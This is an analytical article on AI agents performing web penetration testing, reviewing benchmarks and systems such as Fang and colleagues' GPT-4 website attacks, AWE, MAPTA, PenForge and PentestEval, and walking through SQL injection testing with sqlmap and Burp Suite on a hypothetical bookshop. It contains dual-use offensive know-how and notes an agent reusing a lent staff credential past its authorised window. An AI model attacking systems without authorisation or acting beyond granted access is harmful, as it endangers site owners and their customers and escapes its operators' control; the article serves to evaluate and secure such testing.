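The researchers assembled 70 test applications from Vulhub and Vulfocus, two collections of deliberately vulnerable software. The largest group, with 27 applications, had injection flaws, including SQL injection. The rest had flaws in access control, file handling, configuration or deserialisation (turning stored data back into program objects). They rebuilt each application before every run so that traces of one attack could not help the next.

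A run had two stages. In the first, the agent explored the target and had to name the correct CVE, the vulnerability's entry in the public catalogue. If it failed, the researchers supplied the correct identifier. The agent then tried to exploit the vulnerability in the second stage. There was one measure for each stage:

- **Targeted vulnerability recall** is the number of targets whose vulnerability the agent identified, divided by the total number of targets.
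- **Functional success rate** is the number of targets on which the attack had its intended effect, divided by the number that entered the exploitation stage.

Five open-source agents, all running Gemini 3 Pro, attempted a subset of 50 targets. Each agent was tested with and without a knowledge base of verified templates for proofs of concept, which are short programs that demonstrate a vulnerability.

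| Agent | Recall without templates | Exploitation without templates | Recall with templates | Exploitation with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

The paper's headline finding is that agents can exploit up to 90 per cent of targets when templates give them accurate information, but identify only about half without them. The best exploitation rate without templates was 66 per cent.

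Without templates, the five agents averaged 54 per cent for recall and 57 per cent for exploitation, which is nearly equal. With templates, the averages rose to 87 per cent for recall and 75 per cent for exploitation, so exploitation became the weaker stage. The knowledge base helped a great deal with both stages, but these results don't show that reconnaissance is always the bottleneck.

Yu and colleagues also tested two of the agents on all 70 targets, with GPT-5 as well as Gemini 3 Pro. Recall was 46 to 61 per cent without templates and 80 to 87 per cent with them. Exploitation was 44 to 61 per cent without templates and 64 to 81 per cent with them. The researchers attribute most missed identifications to the agents' difficulty in picking out relevant details from long, untidy scan results. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

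Recall in this test also measures something quite different from exploring the bookshop. To name a CVE, an agent has to recognise a published flaw in a known product. A version number at the bottom of the front page might be enough, even if the agent looked at no other endpoint. The flaw in the bookshop's search has no CVE because the code is the owner's own, so an agent could find `/old-search` and identify `author` as injectable but have no identifier to report.

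This also helps to explain why the templates raised recall so sharply. They gave the agent known products and versions to compare with what it saw, but no such reference exists for custom code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on known flaws and suggest that future tests supply only the endpoint, the parameter and the general type of flaw when reconnaissance fails. That would test exploitation of unfamiliar software more fairly, but measuring exploration would still require a list of what the agent should have found.

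### How failures compound

An agent working alone has to identify a flaw and then exploit it, so its overall success rate is its recall multiplied by its exploitation rate on the targets where it identified the flaw. The published exploitation rate covers all targets, including those where the agent needed help. Multiplying recall by this published rate therefore assumes that an agent is equally likely to exploit a target whether or not it identified the flaw unaided.

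On the 70 targets, Hexstrike-AI with Gemini 3 Pro and no templates identified 38 vulnerabilities (54.3 per cent) and exploited 43 (61.4 per cent). If the stages were independent, the agent would succeed at both on about 33 per cent of targets (0.543 × 0.614), or 23 of the 70. With the templates, the same calculation gives about 71 per cent (0.871 × 0.814).

Independence is a strong assumption. Based on the totals alone, the number could be as low as 11 targets, if the agent mostly exploited the ones it had failed to identify, or as high as 38, if it exploited every one it had identified.

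The paper reports 51 runs without templates in which an agent failed to identify the vulnerability but exploited it after receiving the answer. It doesn't specify which runs these were. They may have been among the five agents' 250 runs on the smaller set, in which the agents identified 134 vulnerabilities and exploited 142. If so, the agents exploited 91 of the 134 vulnerabilities they had identified (68 per cent) and 51 of the 116 they had not (44 per cent). If the 51 were instead among the 280 runs on the full set, the rates would be 68 and 38 per cent.

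On either reading, the agents did better at exploiting the vulnerabilities they had identified unaided, perhaps because well-documented flaws are easier at both stages. Treating the stages as independent therefore underestimates how often the agents would succeed from start to finish. For the 250 runs, that calculation gives 30 per cent, while the count of 91 gives 36 per cent. The 33 per cent estimate for Hexstrike-AI is probably a little low for the same reason.

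## Testing parameters for SQL injection with sqlmap and Burp Suite

The bookshop's inventory lists ten parameters across six endpoints. The agent now has to find out which parameters, if any, let input alter a database query. It tests them one at a time with small experiments and can use a conventional tool for the repetitive parts.

### The testing loop

The `sort` parameter is a good place to start, because an ordinary parameterised query can't protect a column name. The agent first requests Woolf's books sorted by price and keeps the response as a baseline. It then repeats the request to see what differs between identical requests. Next it changes only `sort`, because if it also changed `author` and the page failed, it couldn't tell which value was responsible.

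If a meaningless word in `sort` produces a 500 error, the shop may be copying the value into its query, where the database rejects the unknown column. Or the shop's own code may look the word up in a list of permitted sort orders and crash when it isn't there. More meaningless words would produce 500s in both cases, so sending them wouldn't help tell the two apart.

The agent needs a test that could prove it wrong. It could, for example, send a harmless expression that a database would evaluate to the price column but the shop's code would treat as another unknown word. If the books are returned in price order, the database has almost certainly evaluated the input. If the 500 error comes back, injection is much less likely.

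An example with invented numbers shows how much a well-chosen test can change the agent's estimate. The agent starts by giving `sort` a 5 per cent chance of being injectable. A meaningless word causes an error on 80 per cent of injectable parameters and 10 per cent of safe ones, so an error raises the chance to 0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 30 per cent. The price-order test then succeeds on 90 per cent of injectable parameters and 2 per cent of safe ones. A success raises the chance from 30 to 95 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 4 per cent, slightly below where it started. After a success, the agent should go on to find out what the flaw exposes, but after a failure it should usually record the result and try the next parameter.

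### Judgement and routine

The model's judgement matters most in deciding what to test and what a response means. Choosing parameters well saves more requests on a larger application. If sqlmap needs about 100 requests per parameter, it can test all ten of the bookshop's parameters in 1,000 requests, so the agent saves little by choosing between them. On a site with 5,000 parameters, testing them all would take 500,000 requests.

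Some parameters also need care because testing them changes data. For example, 100 requests testing the `title` parameter in the form for adding books could add 100 junk books to the catalogue. A person or a language model can recognise this risk from the word "Add" on the button, but a scanner needs a rule for it.

Extracting data through blind SQL injection takes almost no judgement. A 32-character value requires up to 224 yes/no queries, and simple arithmetic determines each query from the previous answer. If a model chose every query, it would run up to 224 times and reprocess its history each time. With an average history of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for), one value would use up to 2.24 million tokens. sqlmap sends the same queries without a model and reliably tracks its progress.

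An agent can also write its own script for the repetitive part. Hughes (2026), in *From capable AI models to trusted security testing*, argues against doing this routinely. Mature tools already handle the awkward cases that arise with sessions, malformed traffic and comparing responses, and an agent that rebuilds those functions for each job will do it inefficiently and inconsistently. Hughes writes for PortSwigger, which sells such a tool, but the point about awkward cases is sound. For example, a homemade script that works on the bookshop's search page may not handle a session that expires at the hundredth request.

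### What an agent gives sqlmap and what it gets back

When an agent calls sqlmap, it supplies a request, usually with the session cookie, and specifies which parameter to test. It can add what it has already learned, such as the database product or text that appears only on a successful page. sqlmap reports in text which parameter is injectable and which techniques worked, or that the parameter doesn't appear to be injectable. The agent has to interpret this correctly to decide what to do next.

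Some agents fail before sqlmap sends any requests. Deng and colleagues describe an agent that correctly identifies a SQL injection flaw and says it will extract the data, but fails because it lacks sqlmap or the right documentation for it.

An agent may also give sqlmap the wrong context. It may pass on a form's address but leave out a field the server requires, so the server rejects every test before it reaches a query. Or it may have sqlmap check the wrong page. For example, the bookshop might store a customer's display name at registration and use it in a query only when staff open the customer list. If sqlmap checks only the response to the registration form, it will miss the flaw.

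A lost login causes similar errors. If the session has expired, the bookshop redirects every request for an order to the login page, so the true and false conditions produce the same page and sqlmap reports that the parameter is safe. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) measured how much logins matter when agents try to reproduce known flaws. SWE-agent, a programming agent, triggered 50 per cent of the vulnerabilities when given a login token, 25 per cent when it had to log in by itself, and none without login details. The round figures suggest a small sample. Agents in the study also triggered none of the SQL injection flaws, compared with 63 per cent of those in the most successful category. The paper attributes the poor results partly to the agents' reliance on reading code, and recommends letting them control a browser and watch its network traffic.

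Agents also commonly misread output. Deng and colleagues attributed 16 per cent of the failed runs they studied to agents that misread a tool's output or lacked the knowledge to use it. sqlmap's reports are easy to misread. In one of Dougherty's demonstrations, a preliminary check was misleading, and an agent that stopped reading there would have recorded a vulnerable parameter as safe.

Agents also waste requests. An agent may rerun sqlmap on a parameter it has already tested, or choose the most thorough settings for a page that a single request would have ruled out. If the bookshop limits visitors to 500 requests an hour, a wasteful test can use up the limit and make later tests unreliable, because the server answers them with a blocking page.

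*HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models solved few web challenges even with security tools available. It tested six models that operate a computer through its screen, on a machine with more than 20 such tools, including Burp Suite. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved at most four of 36 challenges, and three models solved none. Changing how the screen was presented to the models made no significant difference, so the researchers attributed the failures to poor reasoning, planning and tool use. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Each run was limited to 30 steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about two more challenges when given more.

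### Burp Suite's AI features and agent

PortSwigger has added language models to Burp Suite in two ways. The first is Burp AI, a set of features inside Burp's existing tools that run only when the user activates them. PortSwigger's *AI features (Burp AI)* describes one that answers questions about a request in Repeater and another that explains a highlighted header or piece of script. A third generates login sequences, which should reduce the number of scans spent on a login page. A fourth filters out false positives, but only from access-control checks, so it doesn't help with false reports of SQL injection.

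Explore Issue is the most agent-like of these features. It tries to exploit a vulnerability that Burp Scanner has reported, and adjusts its approach according to the responses. According to PortSwigger's *Exploring issues with AI*, it works only on issues that the scanner has already identified, so it never examines the bookshop's `sort` parameter if the scanner overlooks it. The feature logs each step, request and response, and stops when the model decides it can't get any further. Users pay in credits, and the charge depends on the number and complexity of the requests a feature makes to the model.

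The second addition, Burp AT, is a full agent. *Introducing Burp AT* (Hutchings, 2026) announced it, and it was released as a public beta in July 2026. The user describes a goal and the agent chooses which of Burp's tools to use. PortSwigger's *Tools* lists functions that cover every stage of the testing loop. The agent can take a baseline from recorded traffic, replay a request with one change, compare two responses, and use Intruder to send many variations. The user can attach a suspicious request as a starting point, so the agent doesn't have to find it again. According to the release notes, *Professional / Community 2026.7* (PortSwigger, 2026), the agent records each vulnerability with the requests and responses it used, so a person can repeat the test.

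PortSwigger's *Burp AT* claims that the results are consistent and repeatable because the tools are deterministic, meaning they behave the same way every time. This is fair for a single comparison or scan, but a model still chooses which tools to use and in what order, so two runs on the bookshop could test different parameters.

The user also decides how much the agent may do without approval. PortSwigger's *Configuring autonomy* sets out three modes:

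- **Manual** uses a permission that the user has set for each tool, either to ask first or to act.
- **Smart**, the default, approves routine actions and asks about any that seem risky.
- **Autonomous** asks only about a few high-impact actions, such as running a script or adding a target to the scope.

In every mode, Burp checks that a target is in scope before the agent acts, and the agent can't use a tool that the user has disabled. This is better than writing the scope into the agent's instructions. Hughes argues that control has to be outside the model, and that having one model supervise another doesn't solve the problem. But Smart mode relies on AI to judge which actions are risky, and PortSwigger warns that it may go ahead with an action the user would have wanted to check. By Hughes's argument, a tester working on a live shop would be safer in Manual mode.

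PortSwigger's *MCP Server* extension also lets other companies' agents use Burp through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving language models access to tools. PortSwigger notes that the outside provider's data policy applies to anything the extension sends. For the bookshop, that could include customers' names and orders in the recorded responses.

Evidence for Burp AT is still limited. Hutchings reports that a closed-beta tester used it to analyse 66,000 lines of compressed JavaScript, which helped expose a critical vulnerability that would otherwise have gone untested for at least another year. The vendor chose this single success, and neither Hutchings nor Hughes gives a success rate. PortSwigger advises users to treat each finding as a lead to verify.

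### An early experiment with GPT-4

Researchers gave a language model control of a browser and a command line more than two years before Burp AT. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built small websites with 15 vulnerabilities, each on an isolated system, and asked agents to attack them without telling them which vulnerability was present. An attack succeeded if the agent reached a set goal, such as stealing private user data, within ten minutes. Each agent had five attempts per vulnerability.

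The agents could use a browser without a display, a command line and a Python interpreter. They also had six public documents about web attacks and a detailed prompt that encouraged them to try several strategies and pursue the promising ones. Of the ten models tested, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, succeeded at least once on 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities. GPT-3.5 managed only a simple SQL injection, and the eight open-source models failed on all 15.

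This is how GPT-4's successes were distributed:

| Successes in five attempts | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 5 | Simple SQL injection; cross-site request forgery (making a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted request) |
| 4 | SQL injection with UNION; cross-site scripting (running a script in another visitor's browser); password guessing |
| 3 | Local file inclusion (making the server run one of its own files) |
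| 2 | Template injection (getting input executed by the program that builds the page); file upload |
| 1 | UNION injection without error messages; cross-site scripting that sends an administrator's page to the attacker; server-side request forgery (making the server send a request for the attacker) |
| 0 | SQL injection needing unusual input; authorisation bypass; JavaScript attacks; combined cross-site scripting and request forgery |

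Four of the vulnerabilities were SQL injection, and GPT-4 succeeded in ten of its 20 attempts on them. The simple SQL injection took an average of six function calls (individual tool uses). The ordinary UNION attack took 44, or 38 without the dead ends, because the agent had to work out the number of columns and the database structure before it could read anything useful. OpenChat 3.5, an open-source model, tried the right attack in every run on the simple SQL injection but never completed it. Fang and colleagues found that it didn't use the site's responses to correct its approach.

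Without the documents, GPT-4 exploited none of the hard vulnerabilities and few of the medium ones. Removing the documents lowered overall performance more than removing the detailed prompt did, and removing both reduced GPT-4 to roughly the level of GPT-3.5. The paper reports a 13 per cent success rate with components removed, which corresponds to two of the 15 vulnerabilities.

Fang and colleagues also estimated that the agent cost $9.81 per success, dividing the average cost of $4.19 per run, over five runs, by the 42.7 per cent success rate for single attempts. They estimated that an analyst paid $50 an hour would take 20 minutes per attempt, so five attempts would cost about $80. They described both figures as rough. The agent's figure is also an average across very different problems. At the same price per run, a simple SQL injection costs $4.19, while no cost per success can be calculated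 for the four vulnerabilities that GPT-4 never exploited.

Finally, the researchers ran the agent on about 50 live websites. They excluded sites that were unlikely to have flaws, such as those with only static pages, and looked for older ones that might be badly maintained. The agent found one cross-site scripting flaw, on a site that held no personal information. The researchers tried to contact the site's creator afterwards but could not reach them. They don't report asking any owners for permission beforehand.

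If each site had one run at the earlier average price, the trial would have cost about $210 for a single minor finding. The agent's detection rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many of the 50 sites had flaws. The trial shows little more than that GPT-4 could find a flaw on a site that nobody had built for the experiment.

### One success in five attempts

In Fang and colleagues' best-known result, GPT-4 exploited 73.3 per cent of the vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts. It succeeded in 32 of the 75 total attempts, or 42.7 per cent, which is the rate used in the cost estimate. It exploited six vulnerabilities in at least three of the five attempts, and only two of them in all five.

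Counting an agent as successful if any of five attempts works makes an unreliable agent look much better. If an agent has a 20 per cent chance of exploiting a flaw, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The chance of five successes is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. Even five successes don't prove that an agent is reliable, since one that succeeds 55 per cent of the time will achieve this in about one of every 20 sets of five attempts.

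Repeated attempts help more with some vulnerabilities than with others. If GPT-4 had had a 42.7 per cent chance of exploiting each vulnerability on every attempt, it would have succeeded on about 94 per cent of them within five attempts (1 − 0.573⁵). The actual figure was lower because GPT-4 succeeded repeatedly on some vulnerabilities and never on others. In the attack on the administrator's page, for example, it never switched to the right method if it had started a run with a different one. The researchers suggested giving it a list of attacks to work through, which would have made it behave more like a scanner in this respect.

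Fang and colleagues chose their measure because an attacker needs to succeed only once. That makes sense for someone who can retry freely and recognise success. But if the agent reports no vulnerability after one run, the bookshop's owner wants to know how likely it is that the site has none, and the single-attempt rate is more relevant to that question.

### Whether the agent added anything

In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, Rohlf (2024) objected that existing tools could already do most of what Fang and colleagues' agent did. sqlmap and Burp could find and exploit the same kinds of flaw by trying many inputs, and testers had automated blind SQL injection more than 15 years earlier. Fang and colleagues did not run either tool on their 15 vulnerabilities, so there was no baseline for judging the agent.

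Rohlf also criticised how little the paper disclosed about the websites and the prompt. In one of its case studies, GPT-4 reads "the source code" to find a parameter in the SQL query. Rohlf took this to mean that the agent could see the server's code, which would have made the task much easier. The paper doesn't make clear whether the agent had this access.

The number of function calls doesn't provide the missing baseline, because the agent had a command line and a Python interpreter, and a single call could have run a script that sent hundreds of web requests. Rohlf's judgment that the totals were comparable to those of conventional tools, or perhaps slightly lower, relied on a guess that a call meant a web request.

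A person who runs sqlmap has already decided to test for SQL injection and chosen a request. The GPT-4 agent wasn't told which flaw to look for, so it had to explore the site, pick a type of attack, recognise when it wasn't working and try another. It also dealt with uploads, passwords and templates, which sqlmap isn't designed to test.

This reply is more convincing for sqlmap than for Burp Scanner, which also crawls a site and checks for many types of flaw without being told which one is present. The agent also had help from its six documents, five of which covered SQL injection, cross-site scripting or server-side request forgery, the categories that account for at least eight of the 15 vulnerabilities. The agent's remaining advantage is that it carried an attack through to a goal, such as logging in with a stolen password, whereas a scanner would normally stop at reporting the flaw. Running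 Burp Scanner and sqlmap on the same 15 sites would have shown how much this advantage mattered.

*How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024) quotes Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, as saying that GPT-4 doesn't unlock anything beyond what an expert human can do. He and Rohlf mostly agree on that. They disagree about whether it matters that a general-purpose model can do the work with little expert help, and a test on 15 undisclosed websites could not settle that question.

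### Specialised procedures in AWE

If fixed procedures are good at routine testing, a designer can build them into the agent from the start, as Jaswal and Baghel (2026) did in *AWE*. Their system first maps an application's inputs. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then uses the map to choose which specialist modules to run. Each module follows a written procedure for one class of flaw and uses the model to suggest test inputs based on the results so far.

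AWE's SQL injection module uses error messages and other clues to identify the database and the likely structure of the query. For blind injection, it follows a set sequence of timing tests suited to that database. A shared memory records what the modules have tried. AWE reports a flaw only if it has concrete evidence, such as extracted data or a script that ran in a browser.

Jaswal and Baghel tested AWE on the same 104 web challenges that Deng and colleagues used, published by the security company XBOW. They compared it with MAPTA, a general-purpose system in which several GPT-5 agents can write and run any code. They used MAPTA's published results rather than running it themselves. Both systems had ten minutes per challenge. MAPTA solved 80 challenges and AWE solved 54.

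The results for seven classes of injection flaw were closer:

| Class of flaw | Challenges | MAPTA | AWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 23 | 13 | 20 |
| SQL injection | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Blind SQL injection | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Template injection | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Command injection (running operating system commands) | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| XML external entities (making the server open files named in an XML document) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
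| Server-side request forgery | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Jaswal and Baghel conclude that AWE dominates on the classes it targets, but their figures don't support this. In their table, each system's solves add up to 46 out of 62. AWE was clearly better at cross-site scripting but clearly worse at template and command injection, even though it has modules for both. Its reported 33-percentage-point advantage on blind SQL injection comes from a single challenge. Both systems solved every ordinary SQL injection challenge, so the test can't show whether the specialised procedure helped.

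The two systems also ran on different models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the design. AWE's lead in cross-site scripting is more impressive because its developers consider its model the weaker one. Before the main test, they compared three models inside AWE on a practice application. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded at blind SQL injection in 70 per cent of trials, GPT-4o in 60 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55 per cent. They report running ten trials for each type of flaw, but with ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o would differ by only one success, and a rate of 55 per cent would be impossible.

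AWE's clearest advantage over MAPTA is efficiency. It used 1.12 million tokens on all 104 challenges, while MAPTA used 54.9 million. AWE's total is about half of what the earlier calculation gave for having a model extract one 32-character value. AWE's median time per solved challenge was 36 seconds, compared with 156 for MAPTA. The total cost was $7.73 for AWE and $21.38 for MAPTA. The gap in cost is smaller than the gap in tokens because AWE's cost per token was far higher.

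AWE also cost less per solved challenge than MAPTA, though the difference is smaller than Jaswal and Baghel report. They give AWE's cost as $0.113, but $7.73 divided by 54 solved challenges is $0.143. MAPTA cost $0.267, so AWE cost a little over half as much.

Together, AWE and MAPTA solved 89 of the 104 challenges, including nine that only AWE solved. Running AWE first and MAPTA only on the 50 challenges AWE failed would cost about $18 at MAPTA's average price per challenge, which is less than running MAPTA on all 104. The true figure would probably be higher, since those 50 are likely to be harder than average. The saving also depends on the flags, which show where AWE has failed. Real applications have no flags, so when AWE finds nothing, the operator can't tell whether it missed a flaw or the page is safe, and would have to run MAPTA there as well.

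## Keeping track of a long test

Testing the bookshop's ten parameters with sqlmap takes about 1,000 requests, and checking what each account can see adds more. Over a run that long, an agent often has to act on something it learned hundreds of requests earlier.

### What the agent has to remember

The list of endpoints is easy to maintain because it grows slowly and rarely becomes wrong. The agent also needs to record which tests it has run on each parameter and the results, or it will repeat some tests and skip others. It needs to track which account it is using and when it logged in.

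It is easier to lose track of which account owns each record. Suppose the shop's owner has supplied two customer accounts, Ann's and Ben's, and order BK-2071 is Ben's. If the agent is logged in as Ann and the shop displays BK-2071, the shop has an access-control flaw. An agent that has forgotten the order is Ben's has no reason to suspect a flaw, because the page looks ordinary.

The agent also has to keep guesses separate from verified conclusions. In the earlier example, a 500 error suggested that `sort` might be injectable, and the price-order test made injection very likely. If the agent records either result as just "`sort` is injectable", it can no longer tell whether it still needs to run the second test.

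### How one stale login spoils later results

Suppose the agent logs in as Ann, and the shop ends sessions after 30 minutes. The agent tests `book` and `quantity` properly, but the session expires just as it starts on `voucher`. From then on, whenever a request needs a login, the shop redirects it to the login page.

As in the earlier example of a lost login, sqlmap reports that neither `voucher` nor the order page's `reference` appears to be injectable. The agent then tries to open Ben's order from Ann's account. It gets the login page, mistakes it for a refusal, and records that the shop protects its customers' orders. If the shop has any of these three flaws, the agent has missed it because its session expired.

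When the agent moves on to the form for adding books, it logs in as a member of staff, and the responses look normal again. Nothing prompts it to repeat the three earlier checks, so its notes still mistakenly list them as passed.

A request with a known answer can catch the problem. Ann's account page shows her name while she is logged in, so the agent can request that page after every 20 test requests, which adds 5 per cent more requests. If her name is missing, the agent logs in again and repeats every test since the last successful check. It must therefore record the order of its tests and the session each one used.

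*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, found that researchers usually treat credentials as fixed settings and have done almost no work on retiring a login token once its authority lapses. In a penetration test, an outdated credential can lead the agent to exceed its permission as well as make mistakes. If the bookshop's owner lends it a staff account for Monday's test, the password may still work on Tuesday, when the agent no longer has permission to use it.

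### Three ways to keep the information

Researchers have tried three main designs, which differ in what they store and what they pass to the model:

| Design | What it stores | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with a growing history | Every action and result, in order | The whole history, or as much as fits |
| Coordinator with specialist agents | An overview of the target and reports from the specialists | For each specialist, one task and the background the coordinator selects |
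| Explicit record | Separate entries for facts such as endpoints, sessions and findings | The entries that bear on the next step |

A growing history is the simplest of these, and it has no handover where facts can get lost. However, the model has to process the whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 300-step test ends with a history of 300,000 tokens, and the model processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 300), or about 45 million tokens, in total. If the model instead received a 10,000-token selection at each step, it would process 3 million. Providers often charge less for text that repeats from one call to the next, so the difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens.

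Models also make poorer use of long histories. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration-testing systems, describes how models overlook material in the middle of a long text. Losing an early fact can then distort later reasoning. Deng and colleagues measured how accuracy declined as a model's context window (the most text it can take in at once) filled up. Accuracy was 94 per cent with the window 40 per cent full, 78 per cent at 60 per cent and 61 per cent at 80 per cent. At 1,000 tokens a step, an agent with a 200,000-token window would reach the 40 per cent mark after 80 steps, and one with a million-token window after 400. The accuracy figures may not apply equally to both window sizes.

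Dropping the oldest text keeps the history short but removes facts that the agent may still need. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026), a paper on long penetration tests, notes that a conclusion often depends on something the agent learned dozens of steps earlier. On the bookshop site, the agent might see Ben's order number at step 12 and not need it until step 200.

### A coordinator with specialist agents

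Dividing the work among several agents gives each one a shorter history. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), from Daniel Kang's research group, describes an early version of this design. A planning agent explores the application and decides which subagents to launch, so a dead end in one kind of attack doesn't fill the planner's history. The team of agents did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agents on 14 real vulnerabilities that the agents had no description of. With so few targets, this ratio could change a lot if the weaker system solved one more.

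In that line of work, people wrote the specialists' instructions in advance. In *PenForge* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the coordinator writes them during the test. PenForge first scans for endpoints, reads the application's pages and looks up background on likely flaws. It then ranks the possible types of attack and creates an agent for the most promising one, with instructions that include what it has learned about the target. That agent has up to 30 steps. If it fails, the coordinator reads a log of what it tried and creates an agent for the next type.

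Huang and colleagues tested PenForge on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 web applications with serious known vulnerabilities. They used the zero-day setting, in which the agent received only an address and a list of eight possible types of attack. Each system had five attempts per target:

| System | Success rate for single attempts | Targets exploited at least once |
|---|---|---|
| PenForge | 20.5% | 12 of 40 |
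| T-Agent, the Kang group's coordinator with prepared specialists | 8.0% | 4 of 40 |
| AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent | 3.0% | 4 of 40 |
| Cy-Agent, a single security agent | 1.0% | 1 of 40 |

PenForge's single-attempt rate corresponds to 41 successes in 200 attempts, five on each of 40 targets. All 41 successes came from 12 targets, where PenForge succeeded an average of 3.4 times out of five. It never succeeded on the other 28, so running it more often would probably add little.

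The comparison doesn't show how much the new design contributed. Huang and colleagues ran PenForge on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but took the other systems' scores from CVE-Bench's own evaluation. They also didn't test PenForge without the tailor-made specialists. They found that in the failed runs, the agents mostly chose the wrong tool or used the right one with the wrong settings. The coordinator had usually given the agents accurate background, so better memory alone would not have fixed those runs.

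The design's weak point is the handover, because a specialist has only the information it receives. VulnBot, an earlier multi-agent system, has a model summarise each finished phase in under 1,000 words. A summary of the bookshop test could easily name the vulnerable parameter but leave out which account the agent was using.

The specialists also have to be reliable. *Incalmo* (2025) describes a system for attacking test networks of several computers, in which a language model plans and ordinary programs carry out tasks such as scanning. When the researchers replaced all these programs with agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system failed in all three test networks. When they replaced only one program at a time, the system could still succeed in all three, depending on which program they replaced. Each agent had only ten interactions per task, which may have been too few. But some drop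 is expected anyway, because every task has to succeed. If an attack takes six tasks and each agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the attack works 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶). If an agent does only one of the six tasks and dependable programs do the rest, the attack works close to 80 per cent of the time.

### An explicit record of the target

The first PentestGPT kept a tree of tasks, each marked as finished, to do or not applicable. According to *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), this helped it outperform models without such a record on 13 practice machines. In long sessions, though, PentestGPT still lost context, gave too much weight to recent information and invented commands. The tree was text in the model's own history, so the model could damage it while updating it.

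*APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) keeps a much smaller log, which records only the step number, the command and whether it succeeded. The team had tried storing full transcripts, but these were noisy and expensive. On a deliberately vulnerable machine with seven services to attack, APT-Agent succeeded in 84 per cent of runs and PentestGPT in 19 per cent. The log can't account for all of the difference, because APT-Agent also has a component that corrects invented command names.

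A log this short would worsen the problem caused by the bookshop's stale login. The agent would see three failed tests and be less likely to repeat them, but the log would omit the redirect to the login page, which is the only clue to the real cause. A useful record for web testing also needs at least the status code and the account.

PentestGPT v2, which Deng and colleagues built after their study of failed runs, keeps a fuller record outside the model's history. The record lists hosts, services, credentials, sessions and vulnerabilities, each with a time and a link to the step that produced it. A program maintains the tree of possible attacks, so the model can't corrupt the structure by rewriting it. At each step, the model receives the path that led there, the facts about the current target and short summaries of other lines of attack. When the agent finds new credentials, it reconsiders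 any line of attack it had abandoned because it lacked them.

Adding the record raised the success rate on the 104 web challenges from 77 to 85 per cent. The agent also took over one more practice machine (12 of 13, up from 11) and one more computer on a simulated company network (four of five, up from three). Deng and colleagues added the record last, so the figures show its value to an agent that already had better tools and planning. The complete system cost a median of $0.18 per web challenge, $4.20 per practice machine and $28.50 for the network.

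A record preserves mistakes as well as facts. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review in which five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. In those studies, agents repeatedly used outdated information or filed information under the wrong machine, account or session. They also accepted plausible output as proof that an action had worked, and passed their errors on to other tools and agents.

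The reviewers want an agent to record several things before it uses a credential it has found:

- where the credential came from and who owns it
- which target the agent may try it on
- when it expires
- which method of checking it the client has authorised

The reviewers also warn against letting the same model carry out an action and decide whether it worked. They base their recommendations on the pattern of failures in the studies. They drew up a reference design from these recommendations but have not tested it as a working system.

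### Success at each stage and in the whole test

The same review concludes that agents can handle separate stages of a penetration test without being able to complete the whole test. Much of the quantitative support comes from PentestEval, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which the review cites. PentestEval has 12 vulnerable web environments modelled on real incidents. It divides a test into six stages, and nine language models attempted the five that follow information collection:

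| Stage | What the score measures | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering possible weaknesses | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
| Filtering out those that don't apply | Overlap with the experts' selection | 0.55 |
| Deciding what to attack next | Agreement with the experts' priorities | 0.25 |
| Writing the attack | Share that had the intended effect | 0.26 |
| Revising an attack that won't run | Share the model repaired | 0.60 |

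These scores measure different things, so multiplying them would not give the chance of completing a test. At each stage, the models received the experts' answer to the previous stage, so an early mistake could not affect a later score.

Some of the models' errors affect how a record should be designed. When the models filtered weaknesses, about half their mistakes came from misreading version ranges. For example, they might judge that version 5.0.20 fell outside a range of 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 written with "≤" signs, but answer correctly when the same range was written in plain words. When they chose what to attack next, they tended to judge each weakness separately and ignore its prerequisites. On the bookshop site, they could give top priority to a flaw in the staff form without having a staff login.

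For complete tests, Yang and colleagues ran every system that used a language model on GPT-4o, three times in each environment. PentestGPT succeeded in 39 per cent of runs when human experts carried out its suggestions and in 31 per cent when an agent did. A simple pipeline with stages in a fixed order also reached 31 per cent. The fully autonomous systems, VulnBot and PentestAgent, did much worse, at 6 and 3 per cent respectively. Nuclei, a template-based scanner that uses no language model, reached 11 per cent.

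The researchers then replaced parts of the pipeline's work with the experts' answers, which shows where the failures began. With the experts' list of weaknesses, the pipeline's success rate rose from 31 to 50 per cent. The experts' filtered list raised it to 53 per cent, and their choice of what to attack raised it to 67 per cent. The largest gain came from correcting the first list, so many runs had already gone wrong before the agent attacked anything. When the pipeline only had to write and revise the attack, it still failed a third of the time.

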